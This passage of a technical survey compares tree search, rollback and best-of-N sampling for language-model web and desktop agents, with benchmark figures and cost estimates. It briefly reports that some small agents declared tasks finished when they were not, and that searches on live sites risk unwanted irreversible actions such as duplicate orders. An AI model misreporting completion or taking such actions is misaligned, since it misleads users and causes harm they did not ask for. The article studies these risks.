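The same thing happens in the shop, where one branch opens the $55 jacket's page, finds M sold out, and goes back. The final path goes straight from the results to the $75 jacket, as if the agent had already known the stock. Omitting the check is harmless here because opening a page takes only a click. It matters more when finding out takes a lot of time or money or can't be repeated, as when an agent tests a customer's reaction to a price by quoting it.

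Clearing the prompt wouldn't remove what the search learned from earlier branches, because the tree's value averages carry it too. If a branch fails because a jacket is sold out, its low value steers the next round toward other branches, even if the model never reads why it failed. LATS passes both the averages and the failed runs to later rounds. ReAct gets only one attempt in an environment whose state is partly hidden, so fairer baselines for LATS are repeated ReAct runs, which get more attempts, and Reflexion, which also learns from earlier ones.

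MC-DML shares this property because all its simulations start from the true state of the game, including the cellar below the trapdoor. GPT-3.5's general advice to carry a light would help in any cellar, but the low average for the trapdoor comes from this particular one. Shi and colleagues didn't test how much of MC-DML's score depends on the true map, which they could have done by changing the unvisited rooms from one simulation to the next.

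Some newer systems aim to keep this information. *Quine* (2026) calls the goal "rollback without amnesia", meaning that a failed branch's file edits should disappear while its lessons stay. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. Choosing what to keep in that memory takes some care, because undoing actions makes some observations false. If a robot opens the fridge, finds an apple and picks it up, and the program then undoes all of this, the memory should still record that there is an apple in the fridge, but not that the robot is holding it.

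Yu and colleagues built their method around this distinction. Their agent follows one path and rolls back only when a review step judges that it is stuck. Its memory keeps facts about the environment, milestones that earlier attempts reached, and the reasons the last attempt failed, but nothing about the present situation. Each failure note has to state the conditions, because a bare "this doesn't work" would lead the agent to avoid the action everywhere. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, the agent's success rate was 70.5% with memory alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, the three rates were within three percentage points of each other.

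Other designs limit what information passes between branches. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the agent alternates between two roles. In the first, it chooses a saved state to continue from and writes an instruction. In the second, it carries out the instruction, seeing only the path that led to that state, so facts from other branches can reach it only through the instruction. *Planarian* filters hidden game state out of the notes that its game-playing agent reads when choosing where to resume. This stops the agent from reading the hidden state directly, but it can still play ahead, die, and go back knowing what killed it.

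All of this assumes that the branches share one hidden state. A company might let an agent search in a test copy of its shop and then place the order in the real one. If the copy's stock list is a week old, the agent can become certain that the $55 jacket is available in M when the real shop has sold out of that size.

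## Can a search go back on a live website?

An agent cannot save and restore a shop's server, so the simplest way back to an earlier page is to return to the home page and repeat the same clicks. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a web agent that goes back this way and tested it on WebArena and VisualWebArena, which use private copies of websites.

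### Best-first search by reset and replay

The agent uses best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring open option. Unlike MCTS, it keeps no visit counts and doesn't average results from deeper in the tree.

On each page, the program samples 20 replies from GPT-4o and keeps the five most common actions. It adds the resulting pages to a list of open options and temporarily gives each one its parent's score, because scoring them immediately would mean more trips back and forth. The program then takes the highest-scoring option and has GPT-4o rate it 20 times from the instruction and the screenshots so far, on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 as WebDreamer. The average replaces the parent's score.

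The search looks up to five actions ahead and examines up to 20 pages, and the agent then goes to the best page found. The agent may take at most five actions per task. To return to a page, the program resets the environment and replays the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | No search | Search |
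|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 910 | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | 812 | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | 812 | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

The agents without search also had only five actions, but that limit doesn't explain the gap. In an earlier test on VisualWebArena, GPT-4o got 19.8% with 30 actions.

As a simpler alternative to search, Koh and colleagues used the extra computing to run the agent several times on each task, then picked the best run with the same scoring method. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the success rate levelled off at 30% after about seven runs, compared with 24.5% for a single run and 37.0% for the full search.

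Much of the gain came from the first step. On the same 200 tasks, searching one action ahead solved 32.0%, two actions 35.0%, and five actions 37.0%, so going from two actions to five added only four tasks. The number of actions considered per page mattered more than the extra depth. With three instead of five, searching one action ahead solved only 26.0%.

The quality of the scores mattered at least as much. With one rating per page instead of 20, the search completed 28.5% of the tasks. With the benchmark's own success check as the score, it completed 43.5%, even though that check gives no credit for partial progress. The check identifies any successful page the search reaches, so the search apparently never reached one in more than half of the tasks.

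### When the same clicks lead somewhere else

Koh and colleagues treat a website as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. This is roughly true of a private copy that nobody else is using. Suppose each replayed step on a public site works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Replaying a five-step path then succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A search that goes back 19 times, replaying three steps each time, has only about a 5% chance that every return succeeds.

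With plain replay, the program can't detect a failed return. It scores whatever page it lands on and stores the score under the intended page. Later decisions may then be wrong, because the old branch has a false score and the agent's actual branch isn't in the tree.

A replay can fail to return to an earlier page because the site's content has changed. The jacket shop reorders its results between visits, so a replay that clicks the third result may open a different jacket. A pop-up, a slow page or a new layout can have a similar effect.

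Going back in the browser does not undo changes stored on the server. If the path to a node on a live site includes adding a jacket to the basket, each replay of that path adds another jacket. After three returns to the node, the basket holds four jackets, though the tree records only one. Researchers who run a private copy of the site can also restore its database.

The program should never try certain actions. Koh and colleagues call an action destructive if it irreversibly changes the website's state, as placing an order does, and they accept that a search on real sites would have to exclude such actions. They suggest training a classifier to recognise them, writing rules for known pages, or building the restriction into the value function. They also suggest simulating these actions with a world model.

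### Reloading a saved address

Replaying fewer steps leaves fewer chances for an error. In *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the program loads the nearest saved web address on the path and repeats only the actions after it. To restore the $75 jacket's page with size M selected, it loads the jacket's address and makes one click. If the address loads reliably, the chance of restoring the page rises from 77% to 95%.

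The program also opens unexplored pages in the background when a promising action is a link with a visible address. It leaves typing and menu choices until the agent is on the page. The agent splits each task into subtasks and keeps a record of what it has tried on each page. It solved 35.8% of WebArena tasks and took up to 40.4% less time than earlier methods.

Reloading a page's URL restores only part of its state. It usually doesn't restore typed text, an open menu or a chosen size, and it never undoes a change on the server.

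Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, had an agent return to earlier pages only by loading their addresses, and tested this on live websites. After each action, a language model judges the new page and decides whether to continue. If it decides to go back, it chooses which page to return to, which may be several steps back.

They compared this with best-first search and with an agent that plans no returns but can still press the back button. Every agent had 16 steps per task, and the figures are averages over three runs. WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live are both sets of tasks on real public websites.

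| Model and benchmark | No planned returns | Best-first search | Model decides when to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

Best-first search, which had helped a lot on the private copies, made almost no difference here. Zhang, Fang and colleagues think it switches between pages too often. A page on the right path may show no sign yet that it leads to the goal, so it gets a mediocre score and the search goes elsewhere. A shop's outdoor department page, for example, doesn't mention rain jackets in size M. On Mind2Web-Live with Llama, best-first search switched pages 8.1 times per task, compared with 5.0 for the agent that decided for itself.

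The step limit probably matters too. Koh and colleagues' search could examine up to 20 pages before the agent moved, whereas here the whole task had to fit within 16 steps. LATS also lost its advantage when abandoned branches counted towards a common limit. Going back when the model chose to added 2 to 6 points, but on WebVoyager with Qwen the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. These results all concern navigation, and the researchers note that the method fails when a change cannot be reversed.

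### WebOperator

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) bases its search on a distinction between a website's temporary and persistent state. Temporary state is what the browser currently shows, such as the scroll position, the open tabs and the text in a form. Persistent state includes the site's database and the browser's cookies and stored data. An action counts as safe if it changes only temporary state and as destructive if it changes persistent state.

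The program checks for destructive actions twice. Before a click, it looks at the element. It treats links as safe, as well as buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It treats most other buttons as possibly destructive, as well as pressing Enter after filling in a field.

After the action, the program checks the requests that the browser sent to the website. A GET request normally just fetches data, but POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something, so the program takes any of them as confirmation that the action was destructive.

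The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first check flagged. The second check is also a rule of thumb, since some sites use POST requests for harmless things such as searches or logging page views.

In the published algorithm, the first check also treats every action as safe if the user isn't logged in. An agent that buys the jacket as a guest could therefore click "Place order" without any warning, and the second check would detect the request only after the shop had received the order.

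Once the program has confirmed a destructive action, it marks every earlier page as unreachable and makes the current page the new root of the tree. If the agent orders the $75 jacket, the search continues from the confirmation page. This keeps the tree consistent with the website, but it doesn't protect the user from a wrong order. It can also discard branches unnecessarily. Adding a jacket to the basket normally changes data on the server, so the search would drop its other branches even though the agent could take the jacket out again.

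The program puts off destructive actions while safe ones remain. It also scores actions before carrying them out. GPT-4o writes a checklist of milestones for the task and estimates how far each proposed action would advance it, so the program can reject "Place order" without clicking it. By contrast, Koh and colleagues' search has to open a page to score it.

Going back takes three steps:

- The program finds the nearest checkpoint, a page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh.
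- It opens that address in a second browser tab and replays the few remaining actions there.
- Before each action, it compares the page with a stored snapshot, looking at the element it is about to use and the parts of the page around it. If they don't match, it closes the tab and tries another branch.

The agent's original tab stays as it was until the whole replay has worked, and failures no longer go unnoticed when they make the page look different. But the second tab normally shares the shop's basket and login with the first, so an undetected destructive action would affect both. The check also compares only two observations, and the hidden state can change without altering either. If the last jacket in size M sells while the agent is on another branch, the results page will still match its snapshot.

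Dihan and colleagues compared WebOperator with other tree searches on WebArena, taking the figures for those systems from their papers. One of them is the MCTS agent in *WebPilot*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues. All four systems used GPT-4o.

| System | Search | Search limit | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | best-first | 20 pages per move | 19.2% |
| Branch-and-Browse | best-first | 10 steps per subtask | 35.8% |
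| WebPilot | MCTS | 10 nodes per subtask | 37.2% |
| WebOperator | best-first | 20 steps per task | 54.6% |

WebOperator got the best result with the smallest limit, but its ablations suggest that much of its lead has little to do with search. The ablations add one group of features at a time on 155 WebArena tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| One proposed action per step | 47.7% |
| Only currently possible actions, checked for errors | 53.5% |
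| Several varied proposals, duplicates merged | 54.8% |
| Plain tree search | 51.6% |
| Destructive-action handling and checkpoints | 51.6% |
| Rules for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
| Trial replay in a second tab | 60.0% |

The agent scored 54.8% without tree search, and plain tree search made it worse. The complete system solved eight more tasks than the best version without search. Most of the improvement came with the rules that favour safe actions and delay destructive actions and stopping. With the second tab, the system solved two more tasks. Adding destructive-action handling and checkpoints left the total unchanged, with four more successes on the Reddit copy and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so destructive-action handling could not have caused the losses there, and differences of this size may be due to chance.

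Comparing WebOperator with other systems is also less fair because its prompts include similar examples from runs that another project had recorded on WebArena's websites. A user who asks for a jacket from an unfamiliar shop has no such recordings.

### Is MCTS unsuited to the web?

Dihan and colleagues call MCTS "ill-suited" to websites because it relies on many random rollouts and resource-intensive resets. The objection to resets is sound. Every round of MCTS starts at the root, so the browser has to go back each time, whereas best-first search can continue from the current page if the best option is there. But random rollouts are optional, and the main MCTS agents for the web don't use them.

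WebPilot first splits a task into subtasks and then runs a small MCTS of at most 10 nodes for each one. It adds one action at a time and has GPT-4o write a note about what happened, which it can use when proposing later actions. Its selection formula has the "1 +" of PUCT, so it doesn't have to try every action once. It simulates one further step instead of a full rollout.

GPT-4o scores each new page from 0 to 10 on how well the action worked and on how promising the page is, and the program averages the two scores. Further up the tree, each node takes the highest value among its children instead of their average. This is risky with 10 nodes, because Coulom found the maximum far less accurate than the average after few simulations.

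WebPilot nearly doubled the success rate of Koh and colleagues' best-first search on WebArena, but this doesn't show that MCTS was the reason, because none of WebPilot's ablations replaced MCTS with best-first search. Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran the ablations on 100 tasks that the full system had already solved. Without the planner that creates subtasks, the system solved 48% of the tasks that involved finding information and 24% of those that involved changing something on a site. The planner clearly matters, although choosing tasks this way guarantees the full system 100% and makes every other version look worse.

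*ExACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has the fairest comparison of the two searches. Both ran with GPT-4o on locally hosted copies of websites, with the same tree width and depth and the same way of scoring pages. The figures in brackets show how many times more tokens each search used than ReAct, which doesn't search.

| Website | ReAct | Best-first search | MCTS | MCTS with reflection and debate |
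|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 28.6% | 33.8% (4.2×) | 37.6% (7.2×) | 41.0% (7.4×) |
| Reddit | 13.8% | 21.9% (5.4×) | 23.8% (9.5×) | 28.7% (9.7×) |
| Shopping | 23.2% | 30.3% (5.1×) | 29.4% (8.9×) | 32.3% (10.1×) |
| GitLab | 11.3% | 13.8% (3.0×) | 19.9% (5.7×) | 23.5% (8.8×) |

MCTS did better than best-first search on three of the four sites and slightly worse on the shopping site. It also used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens, so some of its lead may come from the extra computing.

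The last column adds two features. After a task, the program finds the actions whose results differed most from what the model had expected, and GPT-4o writes a lesson about each one, which the program can retrieve in later tasks. To score a page, one GPT-4o call gives reasons that it is promising, another gives reasons that it isn't, and a third sets the score. Yu, Peng and colleagues read through 80 of these runs and found 10 in which their agent beat best-first search. They attributed six of those to the lessons and three to UCT's balance between exploring and repeating what has worked.

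After training on complete records of searches, including the dead ends and returns, GPT-4o could explore a page, judge it unpromising and go back without a separate search program. On classifieds tasks outside its training set, it succeeded 18.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for a version trained only on the final actions. The training records came from websites where going back worked.

Only one of these MCTS agents, *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), ran on a live site. Its task was to book tables on OpenTable, a restaurant reservation site. Its MCTS samples several actions per page, ranks them with a language model, and continues each run until the booking succeeds or fails. The runs also serve as training data, because comparing two branches from the same page shows which action led to the better result.

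| Version, based on Llama 3 70B | Without search | With MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6% | not reported |
| Trained on 600 successful runs | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Trained on pairs of branches from MCTS | 81.7% | 95.4% |

MCTS added 17 points to one trained model and 14 to the other, which is strong evidence that it can work on a real website. The task suits MCTS, though, because choosing a date, a time and a party size changes only what the browser shows, and the tasks all follow the same pattern on one site. GPT-4V judged whether each booking had succeeded, and the search apparently received this judgment at the end of its runs, an advantage that an ordinary user's agent wouldn't have.

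Success also required clicking the button that completes the reservation, and reloading the page doesn't cancel it. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that going back "is not always possible" on real sites, that MCTS may need many risky interactions there, and that this limits where their agent can safely run.

### What a private copy leaves out

WebArena and VisualWebArena give every agent the same websites in the same condition, which makes results comparable but removes most of what makes going back hard on a live site. Other customers don't buy the last jacket while the agent is searching, and a new sale doesn't reorder the search results. Mistaken orders aren't shipped, and no real person receives a message posted by mistake.

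The benchmarks' scoring may also miss stray comments or extra items left by abandoned branches, because a program checks whether the final answer or the final state of the site meets the goal. A search tries more branches than a single run and has more chances to leave such changes, so success rates alone could overstate how well it performs. Counting unwanted changes as well would show by how much.

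On real websites, WebOperator solved 82 of 129 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 63 for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. Most of the tasks involved looking something up on sites such as arXiv, Wolfram Alpha and Google Search, and only three came from Amazon and Booking.com. The test didn't include a version of WebOperator without search, so the gain could come from going back, from better action proposals, or from both. Dihan and colleagues, who developed WebOperator, warn that on a site that changes constantly, every trial replay may fail, leaving the agent to move forward one step at a time. When a site asks for proof that the user is human, WebOperator hands over to a person.

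Few agents in the research literature can undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offer any kind of rollback. Some of these only correct the agent's own memory or a half-finished workflow, so even fewer can reverse an external effect such as a payment.

Some newer designs try to make fewer mistakes that need undoing. Before it starts, the agent in *Avenir-Web* (2026) reads human-written guides to a website and uses them to plan a route, partly because open-ended exploration can lead to an irreversible navigation error that ends the session. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026) presents an agent that runs MCTS over a stored graph of what it knows about an interface. Backing out of a branch in that graph takes no clicks, but the search can go wrong if the interface has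 changed since the graph was last updated.

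## Is the extra search worth its cost?

Even where an agent can go back safely, tree search uses far more model calls and clicks than acting without search. An agent that buys a jacket without search makes one model call per click, so a six-click purchase takes six calls. The agent could instead use the extra calls that search requires to attempt the whole purchase several times.

### One decision with five branches and 20 rounds

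Suppose a search runs for 20 rounds. In each round, the program picks one page, the model proposes five actions there, and the program tries all five and scores the resulting pages. The finished tree has 100 new pages. Suppose also that the chosen page is on average two clicks from the starting page, and that the program returns to it by resetting the site and replaying those clicks.

| Item | Search on the website | Search in a world model |
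|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 calls | 100 calls |
| Predicted pages | none | 100 calls |
| Scores | 100 calls | 100 calls |
| New clicks | 100 | none |
| Replayed clicks | 200 | none |
| Total | 200 calls, 300 clicks | 300 calls |

If each call includes one page of 4,000 tokens, the average Chae and colleagues measured, the 200 calls in one search use 800,000 input tokens. The whole purchase without search uses 24,000. An agent that runs a new search before each of its six clicks uses 4.8 million, 200 times as many.

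The number of model calls depends heavily on the search design. If one call proposes all five actions and another compares the five resulting pages, the 200 calls fall to 40. Repeated ratings raise the number. Koh and colleagues' search could draw 20 proposals and 20 ratings on each of 20 pages, or 800 replies before one real move. Tru-POMDP makes no model calls during its simulations.

Running branches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) describes a desktop agent that uses the same settings as this example, five actions per page and up to 20 rounds. Running branches in parallel made its search up to 4.4 times faster.

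### Single steps or whole attempts?

The main alternative is best-of-N sampling. The agent makes N complete attempts from the start, and a judge, usually a language model, picks one. The 200 calls above would cover 28 attempts at a six-click purchase, including one judging call per attempt.

Whether search makes better use of the same number of model calls than repeated complete attempts depends on how often the model proposes the right click and how reliably it recognises a good result. Suppose a purchase takes six particular clicks. Ten complete attempts use 60 calls, plus a few to judge the results. A simple search can also use 60 calls. On each page, it draws five proposals, scores the five resulting pages and moves to the best-scoring one, never going back.

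| Chance that the model proposes the right click | Ten attempts, judge right 80% of the time | Search, scorer right 80% | Search, scorer right 90% | Search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 26% | 53% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 12% | 22% | 44% | 83% |

With the stronger model, a single attempt succeeds 26% of the time, so ten attempts nearly always include a success and the judge has to be right only once. The search relies on its scorer six times, and the scorer has to be right about 96% of the time for the search to do as well. With the weaker model, a complete success is rare, and the search wins because it keeps each correct click and builds on it. (A real search can return to a branch it abandoned, so it would recover from some scoring mistakes that this one can't.)

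Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, directly tested the effect of scorer accuracy. A language model wrote database queries or short programs for school mathematics, and the researchers compared three ways of using a scorer. Re-ranking, or best-of-N, picks the highest-scoring of five complete programs. Iterative correction revises a program repeatedly. Tree search, here a form of MCTS, builds the program one clause or line at a time.

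The experiment used an artificial scorer that knew the right answer and inverted its score a set share of the time to control its accuracy. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the scorer was right at most 80% of the time. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to beat them. With a perfect scorer, tree search solved 76.2% of the problems in Spider, a collection of database questions, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking.

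Real language models mostly fell short of that accuracy. Shown a right and a wrong query, GPT-4 Turbo scored the right one higher about 76% of the time. Seeing what a query returned raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 90% on Spider and from 64% to 89% on Bird, a harder set of database questions. This is a reason to score pages the agent has opened, as LATS does, instead of pages a model has predicted.

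Even with the improved scorer, tree search was not meaningfully more accurate than re-ranking. It solved 66.0% of the Spider questions, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking, and 22.7% of the Bird questions, compared with 22.3%. It also took about 263 seconds per Bird question, while re-ranking took 18.

Chen and colleagues used models from 2023 and tested no web agents, so their 90% threshold may not hold for other models or tasks. The table suggests that search needs higher accuracy as the number of steps grows and as the model proposing them becomes more skilled.

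Results on agents are mixed. Koh and colleagues' search did better than choosing among repeated attempts, but LATS mostly did worse than ReAct when both had the same number of steps.

### Ten attempts and a judge

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests Behavior Judge (earlier called behaviour best-of-N), a method for choosing among whole attempts by an agent, Agent S3. The tests use OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 Linux desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting.

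Each attempt runs on its own copy of the computer. A model compares the screenshots before and after every action and records what changed, which reduces a long run to a short account. A judge then compares all the accounts together and picks one.

| Model | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each | not reported | 72.6% |

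People solve about 72% of these tasks.

Comparing the attempts with each other was essential. When a judge gave each of the ten GPT-5 mini attempts its own score from 1 to 5, the result was 50.4%, hardly better than one attempt. Tang and colleagues found the same with single steps. Their search solved 64.3% of the tasks when the model compared the five candidate actions with each other, and 58.0% when it scored them separately.

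On 159 tasks, the ten GPT-5 attempts included both successes and failures. The judge picked a success on 78.4% of these tasks according to OSWorld's scoring scripts, which accept only one predefined solution. After a manual check, the researchers put the figure at 92.8%. Most of the judge's remaining mistakes came from errors in the written accounts, such as a missed minus sign.

Using different models makes it more likely that the judge has a successful attempt to choose. At least one of four GPT-5 attempts succeeded on 74.7% of the tasks, compared with 80.5% when four models made one attempt each. But the success rate of the judge's picks rose only from 66.5% to 68.4%, so the judge missed most of the extra successes. Zhu and colleagues use different models within a tree search, and their search needed fewer expansions to reach a correct solution.

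When there were few steps, a single attempt did best, because splitting the steps among several attempts left each one too short to finish. Four attempts sharing 200 steps scored 4.25 points higher than a single agent, and ten attempts sharing 1,000 steps scored 6.38 points higher.

One GPT-5 attempt cost $0.72. Ten attempts, including the written accounts and the judging, cost roughly $7 to $8 per task. Over 100 tasks, the extra attempts add about $700 and solve about seven more tasks, so each additional success costs around $100. A company might pay that to file its tax returns, but someone buying a jacket wouldn't.

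This method never has to return to an earlier page, so it avoids the replay problems of tree search, but it needs N identical copies of the starting state. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that attempts can interfere through anything they share online, such as shopping carts. Ten parallel attempts on one account would put their jackets in the same cart, and if each one ran to the end, the user would receive ten orders. The attempts could stop before checkout so that only the chosen one places the order, but the judge would then have to choose without knowing whether the order goes through.

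### Agent Alpha

An agent that makes separate whole attempts at a task can't reuse a good beginning. If nine of ten attempts fail at the last step, it has needlessly repeated the earlier steps nine times. Agent Alpha runs MCTS on the same desktop tasks so that it can continue from a good partial result.

With GPT-5 mini, it solved 64.3% of the tasks, against 54.3% for Agent S3 with three attempts. It solved 56 tasks that Agent S3 failed, and the totals imply that it failed about 20 that Agent S3 solved. Tang and colleagues describe the computing budgets as comparable, but Agent Alpha took 1,117 seconds per solved task and Agent S3 took 313. The ten-attempt score of 60.2% with the same model is probably a fairer yardstick. It leaves tree search about four points ahead, which is a real advantage but a much smaller one than ten points. (The two scores come from different research groups, so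 even the four points are uncertain.)

Success rose steeply up to 20 rounds and five actions per page, about the size of the worked example, and then levelled off.

Agent Alpha's most important design choice was to give each node the highest score found below it. With the ordinary MCTS average instead, success fell from 64.3% to 45.4%, lower than with three independent attempts. Coulom found the opposite for Go. The maximum works better on the desktop because the same action nearly always has the same result, so the agent needs only one path that works, and averaging in the failed branches hides it. On a live website where a click sometimes fails, the maximum would favor branches that succeeded by luck, as in PlanU's example of the two stocks.

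Agent Alpha still depends on returning to earlier states. Its developers list three main causes of its remaining failures: errors in rebuilding those states, lost memory in long tasks, and gaps in the model's knowledge of particular programs.

Small models get less from extra computing. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested models of 7 to 30 billion parameters on OSWorld, without tree search. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 hardly changed the success rate. The agents stalled less often but more often declared a task finished when it wasn't. Lee and Choi also split the agent in two, with one model proposing plans and another carrying them out. The pair did better with four candidate plans per step than with one, but still did worse than a single model acting directly and used far more tokens.

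This seems to contradict the earlier table, in which the weaker model gained most from choosing at each step. But the table assumed a good scorer, and a small model that can't tell whether it has finished a task is unlikely to be a good scorer.

### Getting more from a small budget

In theory, MCTS makes better decisions as the number of simulations grows, but several 2026 studies found that language-model searches can waste extra tokens or do worse with them.

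A tree search with too few tokens can fail to reach any answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, gave two tree searches between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens per mathematics problem. One of them, an MCTS method called DPTS, spent its early tokens on unfinished branches. With 3,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached an answer, right or wrong, on only 26% of the problems in Math500, a set of competition-style questions. With 10,000 tokens, it reached one on 69%.

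The second method, SSDP, merges branches that look alike and permanently discards the rest. It found answers quickly but used about 2,000 tokens on average regardless of its limit, because it ran out of branches to explore. With the smallest model, this happened on nearly every problem in an easier set of school mathematics. Merging duplicates is also useful in the shop, but discarding too many branches there could remove the only route to the jacket.

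More tokens can also lower the score. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) compares an AlphaZero-style search, which uses PUCT and a trained value function, with ReSCALE, a modified version of it. The tests used Llama 2 7B on school mathematics and the Game of 24.

| Method | School mathematics, small budget | Medium | Large | Game of 24, small budget | Medium | Large |
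|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The large budget was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens in school mathematics and 4,000 to 6,000 in the Game of 24. With a similar number of tokens, both searches did better than choosing the best of 32 complete answers, which gave 53.4% and 54.1%.

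In the trees that led to wrong answers, the AlphaZero-style search kept returning to a few actions and hardly explored the others. A larger budget widened this gap in visits, and the program then chose the most-visited action.

ReSCALE changes how the search divides its simulations at the root. It first draws a set of candidate actions by adding random numbers of a special form, called Gumbel noise, to their log probabilities. Taking the highest totals is a way to sample actions according to the model's preferences without drawing any twice. Then it applies sequential halving. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of eight simulations each:

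- Each of the eight actions gets one simulation, and the program drops the worse half.
- Each of the remaining four gets two, and the program again drops half.
- Each of the last two gets four, and the better one wins.

No action can use most of the search budget early, and the closest contenders are searched the most. In the researchers' ablation, removing sequential halving lowered performance by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

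Another approach is to change the search as the tokens run out. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) multiply the exploration bonus by ρ, the share of the budget still left. Halfway through, the bonus is half its normal size. They also add a bonus for depth,

(1 − ρ) · (depth of the node) / (usual depth of a finished answer)

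so that with a quarter of the budget left, a node halfway to an answer gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The search therefore starts wide and later concentrates on finishing what it has.

With Llama 3.1 8B and budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, this method averaged 43.4% on the hardest Math500 problems, compared with 39.0% for ordinary MCTS and 42.7% for sampling complete answers and keeping the best-scored one. Sampling was slightly ahead at 30,000 tokens. The budget counts only the tokens written while expanding the tree, not the work of the separate scoring model.

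Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, explain why the standard UCT constant works poorly with small budgets. Suppose a node has ten visits and its children all score between 0.70 and 0.75. With C = √2, a child with two visits gets a bonus of 1.52 and a child with three visits gets 1.24. That difference of 0.28 is more than five times the range of the scores, so the search spreads its visits evenly.

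The ExTS method stretches the differences between scores and lets only better nodes grow extra branches. It treats creating a new branch as one more option and estimates its value from how earlier branches from that node turned out. On hard programming problems with a budget of 128, ExTS solved 19.1% and standard MCTS solved 18.1%. Its clearest gain was in designing workflows for a reading test, where it scored 91.0 for $15.26, while always refining the latest version scored 89.3 for $36.70.

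Despite the word "agentic" in its title, ExTS searches over complete prompts, programs, molecular structures and workflows, so it can return to an earlier candidate by loading it again. The other three studies tested only mathematics problems, plus physics problems in Miyamoto and colleagues' case. Sequential halving might work quite well for a web agent because it needs few simulations, but it revisits every surviving action, and on a website each visit adds clicks and another chance of failing to return to the earlier state.

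### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

OSWorld has become much easier for agents since Agent S3 and Agent Alpha were tested. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), compiled by a company that develops its own computer-use model, covers a corrected version of the benchmark. Intelligence-Indeed Agent led it in August 2026 with 90.2%, but one can't tell from the score whether the agent uses tree search. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% using only the screen and one attempt per task.

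Agent Alpha's best score in February, using MCTS with GPT-5.2, was 77.3%. The corrected tasks make the scores only roughly comparable, but within six months a newer model scored higher without search than an older model did with it. Tang and colleagues' main results also don't include GPT-5.2 without search, so they don't show how much search helped that model.

Scores on browser benchmarks are also nearing the maximum. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported scores of 98% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents lost points mainly by misreading the screen. The company describes other public browser benchmarks as close to saturated for the leading models. WebOperator's WebArena result with GPT-4o therefore doesn't show what a current model would score there.

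Search can't add much to a score of 98%, and it is poorly suited to correcting misread values because a model that misreads a page will usually misjudge it too. Giving the agents code tools instead of the browser helped more, raising their scores by two or three points at a half to a third of the cost.

Agents have more room to improve on harder benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks. Steel's *osworld 2*, a page that tracks published results, lists a best full-completion rate of 32.0%, though partial scores have passed 75%. The ranking is rough because entries use different versions and step limits. According to *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, agents struggle most when success depends on hidden state that they have to recover. They also miss information that arrives midway through a task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checks.

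Under those conditions, a search over beliefs should help in principle, because it assigns value to looking and asking. The searches described above might not help, because Agent Alpha has no probabilities for what it can't see, and a message that arrives during one branch may not arrive in the next.

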